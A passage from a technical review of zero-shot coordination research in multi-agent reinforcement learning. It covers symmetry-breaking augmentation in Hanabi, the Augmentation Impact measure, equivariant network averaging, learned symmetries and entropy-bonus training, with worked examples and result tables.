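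The newcomer could try a colour hint to find out how the partner reacts, but this uses up an information token and might lose a useful card or a life. In the lever game, the newcomer could learn the partner's convention without giving anything up, because it saw the partner's first lever whatever it did.

In Hanabi, SBA newcomers deal with unfamiliar colour codes partly by not using them, as agents trained by other-play do. The original idea was instead that newcomers would recognise a partner's convention and follow it. They may also do that, for instance when they interpret their partners' colour hints, but counting the hints they give can't show whether they do. A more direct test would check whether a newcomer's responses to colour hints become more accurate as a game goes on.

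The preference for other hints may also explain some of the gain with other-play partners. Those agents read rank hints as "play this", so a newcomer that gives more rank hints would be a good partner even if it had not learned to adapt.

Hammond and colleagues point out that off-belief agents know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play. If a new partner rarely tells them colours, they can safely play fewer cards, which would lower the score.

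This explains why the scores are low better than it explains why flipping lowers them further. Dividing the average score by the share of games that were not lost gives about 13 points for the newcomers that practised with six SAD partners, compared with about 21 when they play with SAD partners. Slow play by partners who lack information would produce such a gap, but the 13-point average is nearly the same with and without flipping. With flipping, the share of lost games rose from 65% to 70%, and partners who play fewer cards should not lose more lives. The newcomer may be losing lives by misreading its partner's hints as signals to play, since off-belief agents often give hints for their literal content.

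The results after practice with six IQL partners fit the explanation better. The share of lost games hardly changed, while the average score in the other games fell from about 13.3 to 12.5. But this is the smaller of the two drops and could easily be due to chance.

### More versions or more partners

Recolouring takes little compute, but one partner in 120 versions cannot replace a large population. A newcomer that practised with one flipped SAD agent averaged 9.12 with held-out SAD agents, while one that practised with six unflipped agents averaged 13.09. All 120 versions share the same rank code and the same habits about which card to play or discard, so a newcomer needs other partners to learn how these can vary.

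Flipping works better as a substitute for adding partners to a population that already has some variety. Newcomers trained with six flipped SAD partners averaged 15.40 ± 0.49 with held-out SAD agents, compared with 14.69 ± 1.05 for newcomers trained with eleven unflipped ones. This is weak evidence, because the error ranges overlap and the test partners differ. The first group faced seven held-out agents in each split, and the second faced two.

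The tests with other populations allow a fairer comparison, since no partner from those populations has to be set aside for training.

| Test partners | Six SAD partners, flipped | Eleven SAD partners, not flipped |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 16.71 ± 0.22 | 16.61 ± 0.12 |
| Other-play | 17.72 ± 0.26 | 16.78 ± 0.22 |
| Off-belief | 3.85 ± 0.16 | 4.56 ± 0.22 |

With IQL partners, flipping six agents was about as good as adding five more. With other-play partners it was almost a point better, and with off-belief partners it was worse. How useful flipping is depends on how hard it is to train another partner. For someone who has only six, flipping gives much of the benefit of a larger set without training more, provided that the eventual partners don't need colour hints.

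### How general the gains are

The paper's conclusion states that SBA "always improves performance", but results in its appendix contradict this. For newcomers that practised with SAD or IQL agents, the appendix compares SBA with the plain best response across three sizes of training set and four kinds of test partner, giving 24 comparisons. SBA has the higher average in 17 of them. The 7 in which it has the lower average include all six tests with off-belief partners. In the seventh, newcomers that had practised with one IQL agent scored 8.32 with SAD partners under SBA and 8.49 under the plain best response, a difference well within chance (p = 0.713).

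The main text also describes the gain from a single training partner as significant at the 5% level, which is true for SAD (p = 0.021) but not for IQL (p = 0.187). In the appendix, Hammond and colleagues suggest that one IQL agent's conventions are too weak for recolouring to create much variety. The results support the narrower claim that flipping helps when the training partners depend on colour codes and the new partners don't rely on being told colours.

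Apart from the lever results, all of this evidence comes from Hanabi. Its colours are exactly interchangeable and all its symmetries are known, which is true of few practical tasks. Hammond and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025 and presented the new version at a workshop on human-AI alignment. Its abstract describes SBA as a way for AI agents to adapt to human conventions. But every partner in the tests was a program, and none of the Hanabi partners imitated people the way the partners in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* do.

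The gains may not carry over to people. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Clone Bot, which imitates human players, did much better with off-belief agents than with other-play agents. SBA made newcomers better partners for other-play agents but worse partners for off-belief agents. If people, like off-belief agents, often need to be told a card's colour, a newcomer that avoids colour hints could be a worse partner for them than one trained without flipping.

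## Measuring how far policies depend on a symmetry

Flipping a partner's colours helps only if the partner's behaviour depends on them. Training a newcomer is expensive, so it is worth checking for this dependence first. Hammond and colleagues propose Augmentation Impact (AugImp) for the purpose. It is the average change in a pair's score when a random symmetry relabels one of the two policies:

AugImp(P, Φ) = E[ |XP(π₁, π₂) − XP(φ(π₁), π₂)| ]

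Here π₁ and π₂ are uniform draws from the population P, φ is a uniform draw from Φ, and XP is the cross-play score. Because the measure takes the absolute value, a rise of three points counts the same as a fall of three. A value near zero suggests that flipping the partners would add almost nothing new to the newcomer's training.

This requires no training, but the agents have to play many games. In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues averaged over 1,000 games for each pair of agents and each rearrangement of the colours. With 13 agents and 120 rearrangements, that is about 20 million games if every ordered pair counts separately. A random sample of pairs and rearrangements would give a good estimate with far fewer games.

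The absolute value makes the estimate too high when there are few games, because chance differences cannot cancel out. Suppose relabelling has no effect and scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two averages of 1,000 games would still differ by about 0.18 points on average, so a perfectly equivariant population would appear to have an AugImp of about 0.18.

AugImp also hides whether relabelling helped or hurt. Hammond and colleagues therefore plot the signed change for each pair separately, which they call the Augmentation Difference:

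AD(π₁, π₂, φ) = XP(π₁, π₂) − XP(φ(π₁), π₂)

It is positive when the pair did better with its original labels and negative when relabelling improved its score.

### Drivers and levers

AugImp is easy to work out by hand in small games. The figures below are worked illustrations, not experimental results.

In the driving game with one meeting, call x = 2p − 1 a driver's lean, where p is the probability of keeping left. It runs from −1 for "always right" to 1 for "always left", and a coin-tosser has a lean of 0. The score of two drivers with leans x and y is then ½(1 + xy). The flip turns x into −x, which changes the score by |xy|, and the identity changes nothing. Each comes up half the time, so

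AugImp = ½ · (average of |x|)²

A population that always keeps right scores 0.5, and a population of drivers who choose a side by coin toss scores 0. A population in which half the drivers always keep left and half always keep right also scores 0.5, because each driver's preference for one side is equally strong. But flipping adds nothing to this mixed population, because it already contains both conventions in equal numbers.

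With ten equally good levers, suppose each policy in a population of k always pulls a different lever. Two independent draws give the same policy with probability 1/k. That pair starts with 1 point and loses it in nine relabellings out of ten. Any other pair starts with 0 and gains a point in one relabelling out of ten. So

AugImp = (1/k) · 0.9 + (1 − 1/k) · 0.1

which is 0.9 for one policy, 0.26 for five and 0.18 for all ten. Every one of these policies depends completely on the names of the levers, but AugImp falls as the population grows, because most pairs in a large population clash both before and after relabelling.

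The next table compares AugImp with the benefit of flipping. The last column shows this benefit as the newcomer's extra score over two rounds when it meets all relabelled versions of its training partners equally often. The calculation assumes that a newcomer trained without flipping always keeps right if all its partners did, and that it scores nothing in the second round with a partner whose lever it never saw in training.

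| Training population | AugImp | Average signed difference | Benefit of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers keep right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half keep left, half keep right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All drivers toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One lever out of ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Five levers out of ten | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All ten levers | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

AugImp measures coverage (how many of the possible conventions the population already contains) poorly, because it mixes the policies' dependence on labels with how well the pairs happen to match. The plain average of the Augmentation Differences does better. If a population contains every relabelled version of its policies equally often, a relabelled draw is another draw from the same population, so the average difference must be zero. However, an average of zero doesn't imply that the population has this property, as the coin-tossers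 show, and with five levers the average understates the benefit considerably.

Several other things affect the size of AugImp:

- **Rewards.** If a crash costs a point instead of earning nothing, AugImp doubles for every population of drivers. Playing two rounds with partners who never change sides doubles it again.
- **The number of versions.** For a single policy that always pulls one of n levers, AugImp is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two levers and 0.99 for a hundred, though the policy is equally rigid in both cases.
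- **Pairing a policy with itself.** The formula allows this, and it happens in one draw out of k. Leaving such pairs out would lower the value for five levers from 0.26 to 0.1.

It is therefore safest to compare AugImp only between populations of similar size that play the same game under the same scoring rule.

### What AugImp predicted in Hanabi

Hammond and colleagues used AugImp to choose training partners from four sets of Hanabi agents. SAD and IQL agents had much higher AugImp values than other-play and off-belief agents, as expected from how each kind learned. For SAD, recolouring one partner often raised or lowered the score by as much as 8 points.

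The improvements show that these pairs had been failing partly because of how the colours were labelled. Hammond and colleagues point out one IQL pair that plays particularly well under one rearrangement. The two agents may have learned much the same code with different colours, so that the rearrangement translates between them.

Strict scoring could also make AugImp too low for agents with very rigid conventions. A pair that loses all its lives scores 0, and it still scores 0 if recolouring makes it lose them for a different reason. SAD agents from separate runs score so badly together that recolouring can lower many pairs' scores only slightly.

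The more practical question is whether AugImp predicts how much a newcomer gains from flipped partners. With six training partners, the order is right:

| Training partners | AugImp | Gain from flipping, in points | Gain as a share of the points missing without flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | high | 2.31 | 19% |
| IQL | high, but below SAD | 1.04 | 10% |
| Other-play | low | 0.12 | 2% |

Three populations can be put in six orders, so a measure with no predictive value would match the observed order one time in six. The order could also reflect room for improvement, since the largest gain came with SAD partners, with whom newcomers scored lowest without flipping. They scored highest with other-play partners. The last column suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because flipping also recovered a larger share of the missing points with SAD partners.

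These results are consistent with the claim that flipping does little when AugImp is low. They are much weaker evidence on whether an AugImp twice as high would mean twice the gain.

The gain from flipping also depends on the number of partners. Flipping a single SAD partner brought less than half the gain of flipping six. But AugImp would probably be higher for one SAD agent than for six, because the only possible pair is the agent with itself, which starts near 24 points, so its score can drop a lot. AugImp also doesn't depend on whom the newcomer will meet later. The same flipped SAD partners that helped newcomers with unfamiliar SAD agents made them worse with off-belief agents.

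Hammond and colleagues' experiments with a single training partner would allow a stronger test. One could calculate AugImp for each of the 25 SAD and IQL partners and compare it with the gain from flipping that partner. This would give 25 data points instead of three, and would show whether the measure works within a population as well as between populations.

### Other measures give different answers

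Other measures give conflicting results for the same three populations of drivers because they measure different things. The values below are for one meeting and a large population.

| Measure | All keep right | Half left, half right | All toss a coin | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugImp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How much does relabelling one partner change a pair's score? |
| Self-play minus cross-play | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | How much do teams lose when they swap members? |
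| Self-play minus other-play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How much does a team lose with relabelled copies of itself? |
| Distance to the relabelled copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How much does relabelling change behaviour? |
| Divergence between partners, in bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | How differently do the partners behave? |
| Accuracy in spotting relabelled records | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Are some versions more common than others? |

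**Self-play minus cross-play** is the most common of these in work on zero-shot coordination:

average of J(π) − average of XP(π₁, π₂) over separately trained pairs

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is zero when everyone keeps right, so it can miss a dependence on labels that all the runs share. It can also be large for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Muglich and colleagues trained five Hanabi agents by other-play with all 120 colour rearrangements. The agents scored 23.81 in self-play and only 8.61 in cross-play. Averaging each policy over its 120 versions makes it exactly equivariant, but this raised the median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70. So most of the gap must come from something other than the colour names, unless the averaging itself damaged the policies.

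An average also doesn't show how much scores vary between pairs. Muglich and colleagues' agents trained by ordinary self-play had a mean cross-play score of 4.02 but a median of 0.12, so most pairs scored almost nothing and a few did much better. The pairs aren't independent observations, because each agent appears in several of them. Forkel and colleagues give a corrected way to estimate the average and its standard error, which they say differs from the method used in earlier papers.

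**Self-play minus other-play** isolates the part of the loss that symmetry can explain:

J(π) − J_OP(π)

where J_OP is the other-play score. One trained team is enough to calculate the difference. For two drivers with the same lean x, it equals ½x².

A value of zero doesn't guarantee that separately trained agents will coordinate well. In the two-lever game of Treutlein and colleagues, the "repeat" and "switch" policies each score as well with relabelled copies of themselves as with exact copies, but a pair with one of each averages −½ instead of ½. If half the training runs learn each policy, separately trained agents average 0.

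In their own cross-play tests, Treutlein and colleagues relabelled the policies at random before pairing them. This step makes it possible to split the ordinary gap into three parts. Write SP for the average self-play score, OP for the average other-play score, XP for ordinary cross-play and XP* for cross-play after random relabelling:

SP − XP = (SP − OP) + (OP − XP*) + (XP* − XP)

The first part is the loss from labels. The second is the loss from conventions that relabelling can't turn into each other, such as repeating and switching. The third is negative when separate runs tend to settle on the same labels, which hides some of the loss.

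When everyone keeps right, the parts are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the total gap is 0. When half the drivers keep left and half keep right, the parts are 0.5, 0 and 0. In the two-lever game with an even split between the two policies, the second part accounts for the whole gap of 0.5. With all three parts reported, a researcher could tell whether to flip the partners or look for partners with other kinds of convention.

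**The distance between a policy and its relabelled copy** ignores scores and looks only at behaviour. A natural measure of departure from equivariance is

D(π) = E[ ½ Σ over a of |π(a|τ) − φ(π)(a|τ)| ]

averaged over symmetries φ and histories τ. For a driver with lean x at a single meeting, D = ½|x|. The measure also counts harmless habits, such as which arm a driver rests on the window.

The measure D also has a practical problem. The original policy's response to the flipped history determines how the relabelled copy responds to a familiar one. A right-hand driver may never have encountered that flipped history, so its response there can be an accident of training. D can then be large even though the difference never arises when the driver interacts with its usual partners.

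### How much variety the partners already have

To judge whether flipping will add anything, one needs to know what the population already contains. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured the variety of training partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They replayed recorded situations to all the partners and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their choices:

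JSD = E over s of [ H(π̄(·|s)) − (1/N) Σ H(πⱼ(·|s)) ]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, and π̄ is the average of the N partners' policies in situation s. The first term is large when the population as a whole is hard to predict. The second term subtracts the part that comes from individual partners acting at random. Drivers who toss a coin each time they choose a side therefore score 0, as do drivers who all keep right. An even mix of drivers who always keep left and drivers who always keep right scores one bit.

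A population with a high average can still contain near-duplicates, so Zhang and colleagues also report the lowest divergence between any two partners. In one kitchen, a population trained to be diverse scored 0.200 overall, but two of its members were only 0.005 apart.

More variety didn't always go with better results. The partners from Zhang and colleagues' method had the lowest overall divergence of the four populations (0.299, against 0.429 for the highest), but the agent trained with them scored highest with 73 human players. That agent had also trained in many different kitchens, which may have mattered more than the variety of its partners. *PopGen* (2026) reports a closer link, in tests that filled eight places with one to eight distinct partners, copied as needed. Variety and the newcomer's scores with new partners both rose with the number of distinct partners, and adding the fourth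 raised scores by 34%. Because variety rose with the number of distinct partners, the tests can't separate their effects.

The divergence could also be used for AugImp's original purpose. The measure would be how much the divergence increases when every relabelled copy of every partner is added to the population. It would rise from 0 to 1 bit for drivers who all keep right, but wouldn't rise for the even mix or the coin-tossers. With ten levers, the increase would be 3.3 bits for a population with one policy, 1 bit for five policies and zero for ten. The benefit of flipping ranks these populations in the same order. Like D, this measure would count habits that don't affect the score.

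Another approach is to train a program to tell original records from randomly relabelled ones. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, did this for images, three-dimensional shapes and molecules. Half the records keep their original orientation, the other half get a random one, and the measure is the program's accuracy on records it hasn't seen. If an object has r possible versions and the data contain m of them equally often, the best possible accuracy is

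1 − m/(2r)

Applied to the levers, this gives 0.95 for one policy, 0.75 for five and 0.5 for ten, so it does track coverage.

Even a good measure of coverage may not predict whether relabelling will help. Lawrence and colleagues' program was right 98.3% of the time for QM9, a collection of small molecules, so the molecules' orientations were far from random. Training on rotated copies still helped, or did no significant harm, for nearly all the properties predicted. The program was also right more than 90% of the time for ModelNet40, a collection of household and other objects, but there training on rotated copies lowered accuracy on the original test objects from about 78% to 62%. Orientation helps to identify an object, and random rotation removes that clue. Flipping drivers likewise removes a useful clue when most of the drivers a newcomer will meet keep right.

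Partners can behave differently without requiring different responses, as when two drivers differ only in where they rest an arm. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, therefore includes a measure based on scores. It trains a best response to each partner and tests every response with every partner. If each response does well only with its own partner, a newcomer needs to tell the partners apart, as with drivers who keep left and drivers who keep right. *JaxAHT* also compares recordings of play, since two responses may fail with each other's partners only because both are brittle.

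Following earlier work, the same library divides a newcomer's score by the best response's score with that partner. Dividing AugImp in a similar way would stop it depending on the units of reward, but it would still depend on where zero is set. For drivers who all keep right, AugImp divided by the best score is 0.5 if a crash scores 0 and 1 if a crash scores −1. The best response is also hard to find in practice. Newcomers trained with many partners sometimes outscore the supposed best response to one of them.

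### When the task itself is uneven

All the measures that use relabelling rely on φ being an exact symmetry. If it isn't, the score can change because the task has changed, even when the policies don't depend on labels. *JaxAHT* and Hammond and colleagues use card colours that are exactly interchangeable, but the left-right symmetry of roads is less exact.

*Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) measures the mismatch in the task directly. One of its two quantities is the largest difference in reward between a situation and its relabelled version:

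|R(s, a) − R(φ(s), φ(a))| ≤ ε_R

ε_R measures how much rewards change when left and right are swapped. If matching on the right earns 1 + b and matching on the left earns 1, then ε_R is b. A second quantity measures the same kind of change in transitions. Together they bound how much performance a team can lose by using an equivariant policy on roads that are only roughly symmetric.

A small irregularity can have wide effects. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) compares the best achievable value V* of each state s with that of its rotated counterpart gs:

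|V*(s) − V*(gs)| / |V*(s)|

In its example, the goal rotates by 90 degrees while the obstacles stay in place. The error is largest where an obstacle overlaps its rotated image, but it spreads to surrounding states because a state's value depends on where an agent can go from there.

Flipped partners would pass such an error on to the newcomer. Suppose matching on the right earns 1 + b, matching on the left earns 1, and the newcomer practises with right-hand drivers. In the flipped episodes, it would record both cars keeping left and earning 1 + b, so it would learn to overvalue the left by b, however accurately AugImp had measured its partners' dependence on the side of the road.

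## 2021 to 2026: building in, learning or inducing symmetry

Other-play and SBA both need a list of the task's symmetries before training starts. Such a list is easy to write for Hanabi, but Muglich and colleagues note that searching for one in a large task can take an infeasible amount of computation. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers tried building symmetry into the agents' networks, learning relabellings from trained agents, and changing the training so that equivariant policies emerge without a list.

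### Averaging a network over relabellings

Other-play encourages equivariance but doesn't guarantee it, because the network has to learn from examples that red and green hints call for corresponding answers. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the property into the network. Before each move, their program relabels the agent's history in several ways, runs the same network on every version, translates the answers back and averages them. For a policy π and a set G of relabellings, the averaged policy is

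S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) · Σ over φ in G of π(φ(a) | φ(τ))

Relabelling the history first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the answer changes only by the same relabelling. This works only if applying two members of G in a row always gives another member of G.

Averaging removes a driver's preference for one side but doesn't make the driver better at adapting. The copier that starts on the right becomes a driver who tosses a coin to choose the first side and then copies. The driver who always keeps right becomes one who tosses a coin at every meeting, even after seeing which side the other car uses.

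The Hanabi networks also have a memory, which each relabelled copy would update differently. Muglich and colleagues average these memories after every turn as well. To limit computation, they use only 5 or 10 of the 120 colour rearrangements. If the colours are placed around a circle, the 5 are the rotations and the 10 are the rotations and reflections. Averaging makes two policies identical if they differ only by a member of G. But a random colour rearrangement has only a one in twelve chance of being among the 10, so most pairs of colour codes still differ after averaging.

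The method also works on finished agents, without further training. These are the average cross-play scores for four kinds of agent:

| Agents | As trained | Averaged over 5 | Averaged over 10 | Lost games, as trained | Lost games, averaged over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
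| Off-belief, level 5 | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

With 10 rearrangements, the gains are very unlikely to be chance for the first three kinds of agent (p below 0.0003) but less certain for off-belief agents (p of about 0.09). Averaging leaves an exactly equivariant policy unchanged, so the gain for other-play agents shows that they were not exactly equivariant, although they had trained with all 120 rearrangements. SAD agents improved but still lost most of their games. Muglich and colleagues point out that averaging many sharply different answers can produce nearly random play.

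They also trained new agents with the 10 rearrangements and then averaged the finished networks. These agents scored 16.08 ± 0.42 in cross-play, no better than the older other-play agents after averaging, so most of the benefit seems to come from the averaging. In 2022, averaging brought a small improvement on off-belief learning, which was then the best method for Hanabi, but later methods have outperformed both.

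### Learning relabellings from trained agents

A designer who has no list of a task's symmetries can look for them in the agents' behaviour. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, argued that the only symmetries that matter for coordination are those that turn one team's good solution into another that is incompatible with it. Their program trains several teams and searches for relabellings that turn one team's behaviour into another's. It then trains new teams by other-play with those relabellings, and repeats both steps until cross-play scores match self-play scores.

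In Bullard and colleagues' test, a robot moves to signal one of five goals, and a camera has to guess the goal. One of the 17 possible movements uses the least energy, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal energy use within each group. Some goals are also more common than others. Agents that haven't trained together can therefore coordinate by using lower-energy movements for more common goals and treating all movements in a group alike. Agents trained separately with the method gave the right goal an average probability of 0.93, the same as other-play with the true list of symmetries, compared with 0.24 for ordinary self-play. When movements used no energy or all goals were equally common, the method's score fell to 0.27 or less. Bullard and colleagues warn that badly trained teams can also cause the program to find false relabellings.

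*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich et al., 2025) widens what counts as a symmetry. Suppose two drivers who keep left earn their point at once, while two who keep right earn it one step later. Swapping left and right changes when rewards arrive, so it isn't a symmetry of the task, and other-play with exact symmetries would be no different from self-play. But both conventions earn 1 point in total, and drivers from separate runs will clash as often as before. One of the paper's toy games has this structure.

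The wider definition starts with policies that choose each action with a probability that depends on its value:

π(a | τ) is proportional to exp( Q(τ, a) / α )

Here Q(τ, a) is again the expected score after taking action a, and the temperature α controls how often the agent picks a worse action. The optimal policies are the joint policies of this form with the highest self-play score. A relabelling is an expected return symmetry if it always turns one optimal policy into another, as every exact symmetry of the task does.

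The randomness prevents a relabelling from changing a team's behaviour without affecting its score. A team that never deviates from its plan never reaches many of the game's situations, so a relabelling could mix up its responses to them and leave its score the same. A new partner might well lead the team into those situations.

The definition is strict about this randomness. In the conference version of the paper, Muglich and colleagues used a cat-and-dog game in which a right guess earns 10 points for a cat and 11 for a dog, and turning the light on earns 0.01. The codes "on means cat" and "on means dog" both average 10.505 points, although no exact symmetry connects them. The revised paper replaces this example, perhaps because it doesn't quite fit the definition. When Bob follows the code, sending the right signal for a cat instead of the wrong one gains 20.01 points if "on" means cat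 and 19.99 if "off" does. The action probabilities depend on these gains, so swapping the signals does not produce a policy of exactly the required form.

For Hanabi, each designer learns approximate versions of these symmetries separately:

1. Train six teams by self-play and freeze them.
2. Choose two moves to exchange at random. A player has 20 possible moves, which gives 190 pairs, and each designer tries 64 exchanges.
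3. For each exchange, train a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen teams still score as highly as possible.
4. Favour relabellings that also preserve scores when combined with others, and that restore the original when applied twice.
5. Keep the 11 relabellings that preserve scores best, and use them for other-play in place of the colour rearrangements.

With the same basic learning algorithm, five agents of each kind scored as follows:

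| Training | Relabellings | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with colour rearrangements | 120 | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with learned relabellings | 11 | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Cross-play scores were 13 points higher with the 11 learned relabellings than with the full list of exact ones. This is probably because step 2 can swap any two moves, such as a colour hint and a rank hint, so training can also discourage codes that have nothing to do with colour. Averaging already trained other-play agents over the learned relabellings also raised their median cross-play score from 8.14 to 9.91.

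Other-play scored lower in this comparison than in earlier work, where Hu and colleagues' best other-play agents reached 22.07 in cross-play. Expected return symmetries therefore greatly improved results in one training set-up but did not set a new record.

The results were less encouraging in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game Overcooked. Learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two narrowed mostly because the agents scored much worse with the partners they had trained with.

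Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the policies it learns from. It is also very sensitive to the network's starting point. The relabelling that changes nothing preserves every score, so a more useful relabelling can't do better on the basic objective. In the toy game, the researchers had to add a small push away from it before the program found the swap. The method also doesn't resolve the tie between repeating and switching that Treutlein and colleagues found in the two-lever game.

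### A bonus for acting at random

Forkel and colleagues take a simpler approach, which they first published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026. They use ordinary self-play but pay the agents a larger bonus for acting unpredictably. The measure of unpredictability is entropy:

H(π(·|τ)) = − Σ over a of π(a|τ) · log π(a|τ)

With two actions, the entropy is 0 for a driver who always keeps right and about 0.69 for one who tosses a coin. A coefficient, again written α, sets the size of the entropy bonus. Many learning algorithms already include a small bonus of this kind to encourage exploration.

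The driving game shows why a larger bonus can prevent a convention from forming. Let x and y be two drivers' leans, which run from −1 (always right) to 1 (always left). For the first driver, keeping left is worth y points more than keeping right. With the entropy bonus, that driver's best lean is

x = tanh( y / (2α) )

If two drivers settle on the same lean x, then x = tanh(x / (2α)). When α is below ½, this equation has one solution on each side of zero, and learning ends at one of them. At α = 0.4, each driver picks the favoured side about 86% of the time. When α is above ½, the only solution is x = 0, so both drivers end up choosing left or right with equal probability, whatever lean they started with.

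A coin toss earns only ½, but the bonus is more useful in the game where stopping always earns 1 point. Forkel and colleagues found that agents in this game no longer favoured a side once α passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. By the same kind of calculation, drivers at α = 1.2 stop 44% of the time and take each side 28% of the time. After training, a greedy step makes each agent always take its most probable action, so the drivers always stop and earn 1 point with any partner.

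The paper's theorem extends the first part of this argument to every Dec-POMDP. Each task has a finite threshold above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy must be equivariant, because any relabelled version of it would also be a solution, and there is only one. Separate runs therefore produce the same agents, and cross-play equals self-play.

The theorem assumes that the learner stores a separate number for each action after each history and follows the exact gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also claimed convergence for the larger, noisy steps that practical algorithms take. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof, although they still believe it is true. The evidence for neural networks playing Hanabi comes from experiments.

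The bonus must also reward random action in the current situation, but not actions that lead to more randomness later. Suppose two drivers who match sides go on to a second round with ten equally worthless options. If the bonus counted that round's randomness in advance, the drivers would have an extra reason to match sides, and raising α would strengthen it.

The greedy step works because, once learning has settled, more probable actions are also more valuable ones:

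log π(a|τ) = Q(τ, a)/α + a constant that depends only on τ

An agent can therefore act quite randomly during training and still learn which action is best. But Q measures the value of each action when everyone continues to act at random, as they did in training. The best action with such a partner may not be best with a partner who has also become greedy.

### Results in Hanabi and beyond

These are the scores after the greedy step, from four training runs per setting, or five for five players:

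| Players | Self-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, low coefficient | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient is 0.01 and the higher one is 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. In the four-player game, agents trained with the low coefficient almost always failed with partners they had not trained with. Raising the coefficient made them play nearly as well with such partners as with their training partners, but lowered their self-play score by 0.25 points.

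The two-player score of 24.45 also beat the previous best of 24.30, which off-belief methods had reached. Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient from earlier runs and then trained new agents for the comparison, so lucky runs in the search didn't inflate the score. A two-player run took over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with over 240 hours for their six-level version of off-belief learning.

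The two-player score at the low coefficient is less certain, because an appendix gives 22.78 instead of 15.45 for what appear to be the same settings and doesn't explain the difference. With so few runs, one incompatible agent can change the average a lot. The three- and four-player results are stronger evidence that the coefficient matters, because the differences there are over 20 points.

A high entropy coefficient is not enough by itself to make agents compatible. The result also depends on a setting that controls how far the learner relies on its own estimates of future rewards, which may favour one convention by accident. With the entropy coefficient fixed at 0.05, lowering this setting from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94. Raising it to 1.0 instead reduced both the self-play and cross-play scores to 14.96. Agents whose networks had no memory also needed a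 higher entropy coefficient to become compatible than agents whose networks had memory.

The method fails where good coordination requires a reliable partner. In the cat-and-dog game, when the penalty for showing Bob the pet is 3 points, agents trained with a high enough coefficient get the best equivariant score of 7. When the penalty is 8, showing the pet would still score 2 if Bob then always guessed right, but the trained Alice ends the game for 1 point instead.

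A calculation at α = 8 shows why. After seeing the pet, Bob guesses right 71% of the time and wrong 6% of the time, and otherwise declines to guess. Showing him the pet therefore gains about 6.8 points before the deduction for doing so. That is enough to justify showing it when the deduction is 3 points, but not when it is 8. The greedy step would make Bob reliable, but by then Alice has learned to end the game.

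Something similar happens if two drivers earn 3 points for matching sides, 2 for both waiting and nothing otherwise. With a partner who chooses almost at random, picking a side earns about 1 point on average and waiting about ⅔. Greedy agents therefore choose each side half the time and average 1.5 points, although they would earn 2 if both waited.

Forkel and colleagues saw the same weakness on a larger scale in Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests how well agents track one another's beliefs. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was too high for the agents to learn to play effectively. In the original Overcooked, by contrast, cross-play after the greedy step could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, at least five times the values in the earlier studies they cite.

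*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which mainly proposes letting agents see where their partners are looking, also tested high-entropy training. In a game where two agents must pick the same one of five cards, no entropy coefficient up to 100,000 raised cross-play scores above chance. In a foraging game, high-entropy training raised both self-play and cross-play scores but didn't fully close the gap between them. An entropy bonus is easy to try because it needs no list of symmetries, but whether it works depends on the task.

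### What an incomplete list can miss

A designer's list of symmetries may be correct and still leave out conventions that matter. OvercookedV2 is an example. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed it after finding that many failures in the original Overcooked had little to do with incompatible conventions. Agents often failed with strangers because slight differences in timing or movement led to situations they had never seen.

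To test this explanation, Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together, though the agents still trained only with their own partners. In one kitchen, this raised the cross-play score from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In another, it rose from 59 to 140, still 44 below self-play. The agents mainly needed practice in more situations, so flipping labels would not have solved this problem.

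OvercookedV2 hides information from the cooks. In its Demo Cook Simple layout, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to work it out from what the first carries and puts in the pot. The two recipe ingredients are interchangeable, so other-play can relabel them separately for each agent. In the original study, other-play's average cross-play score was 47.

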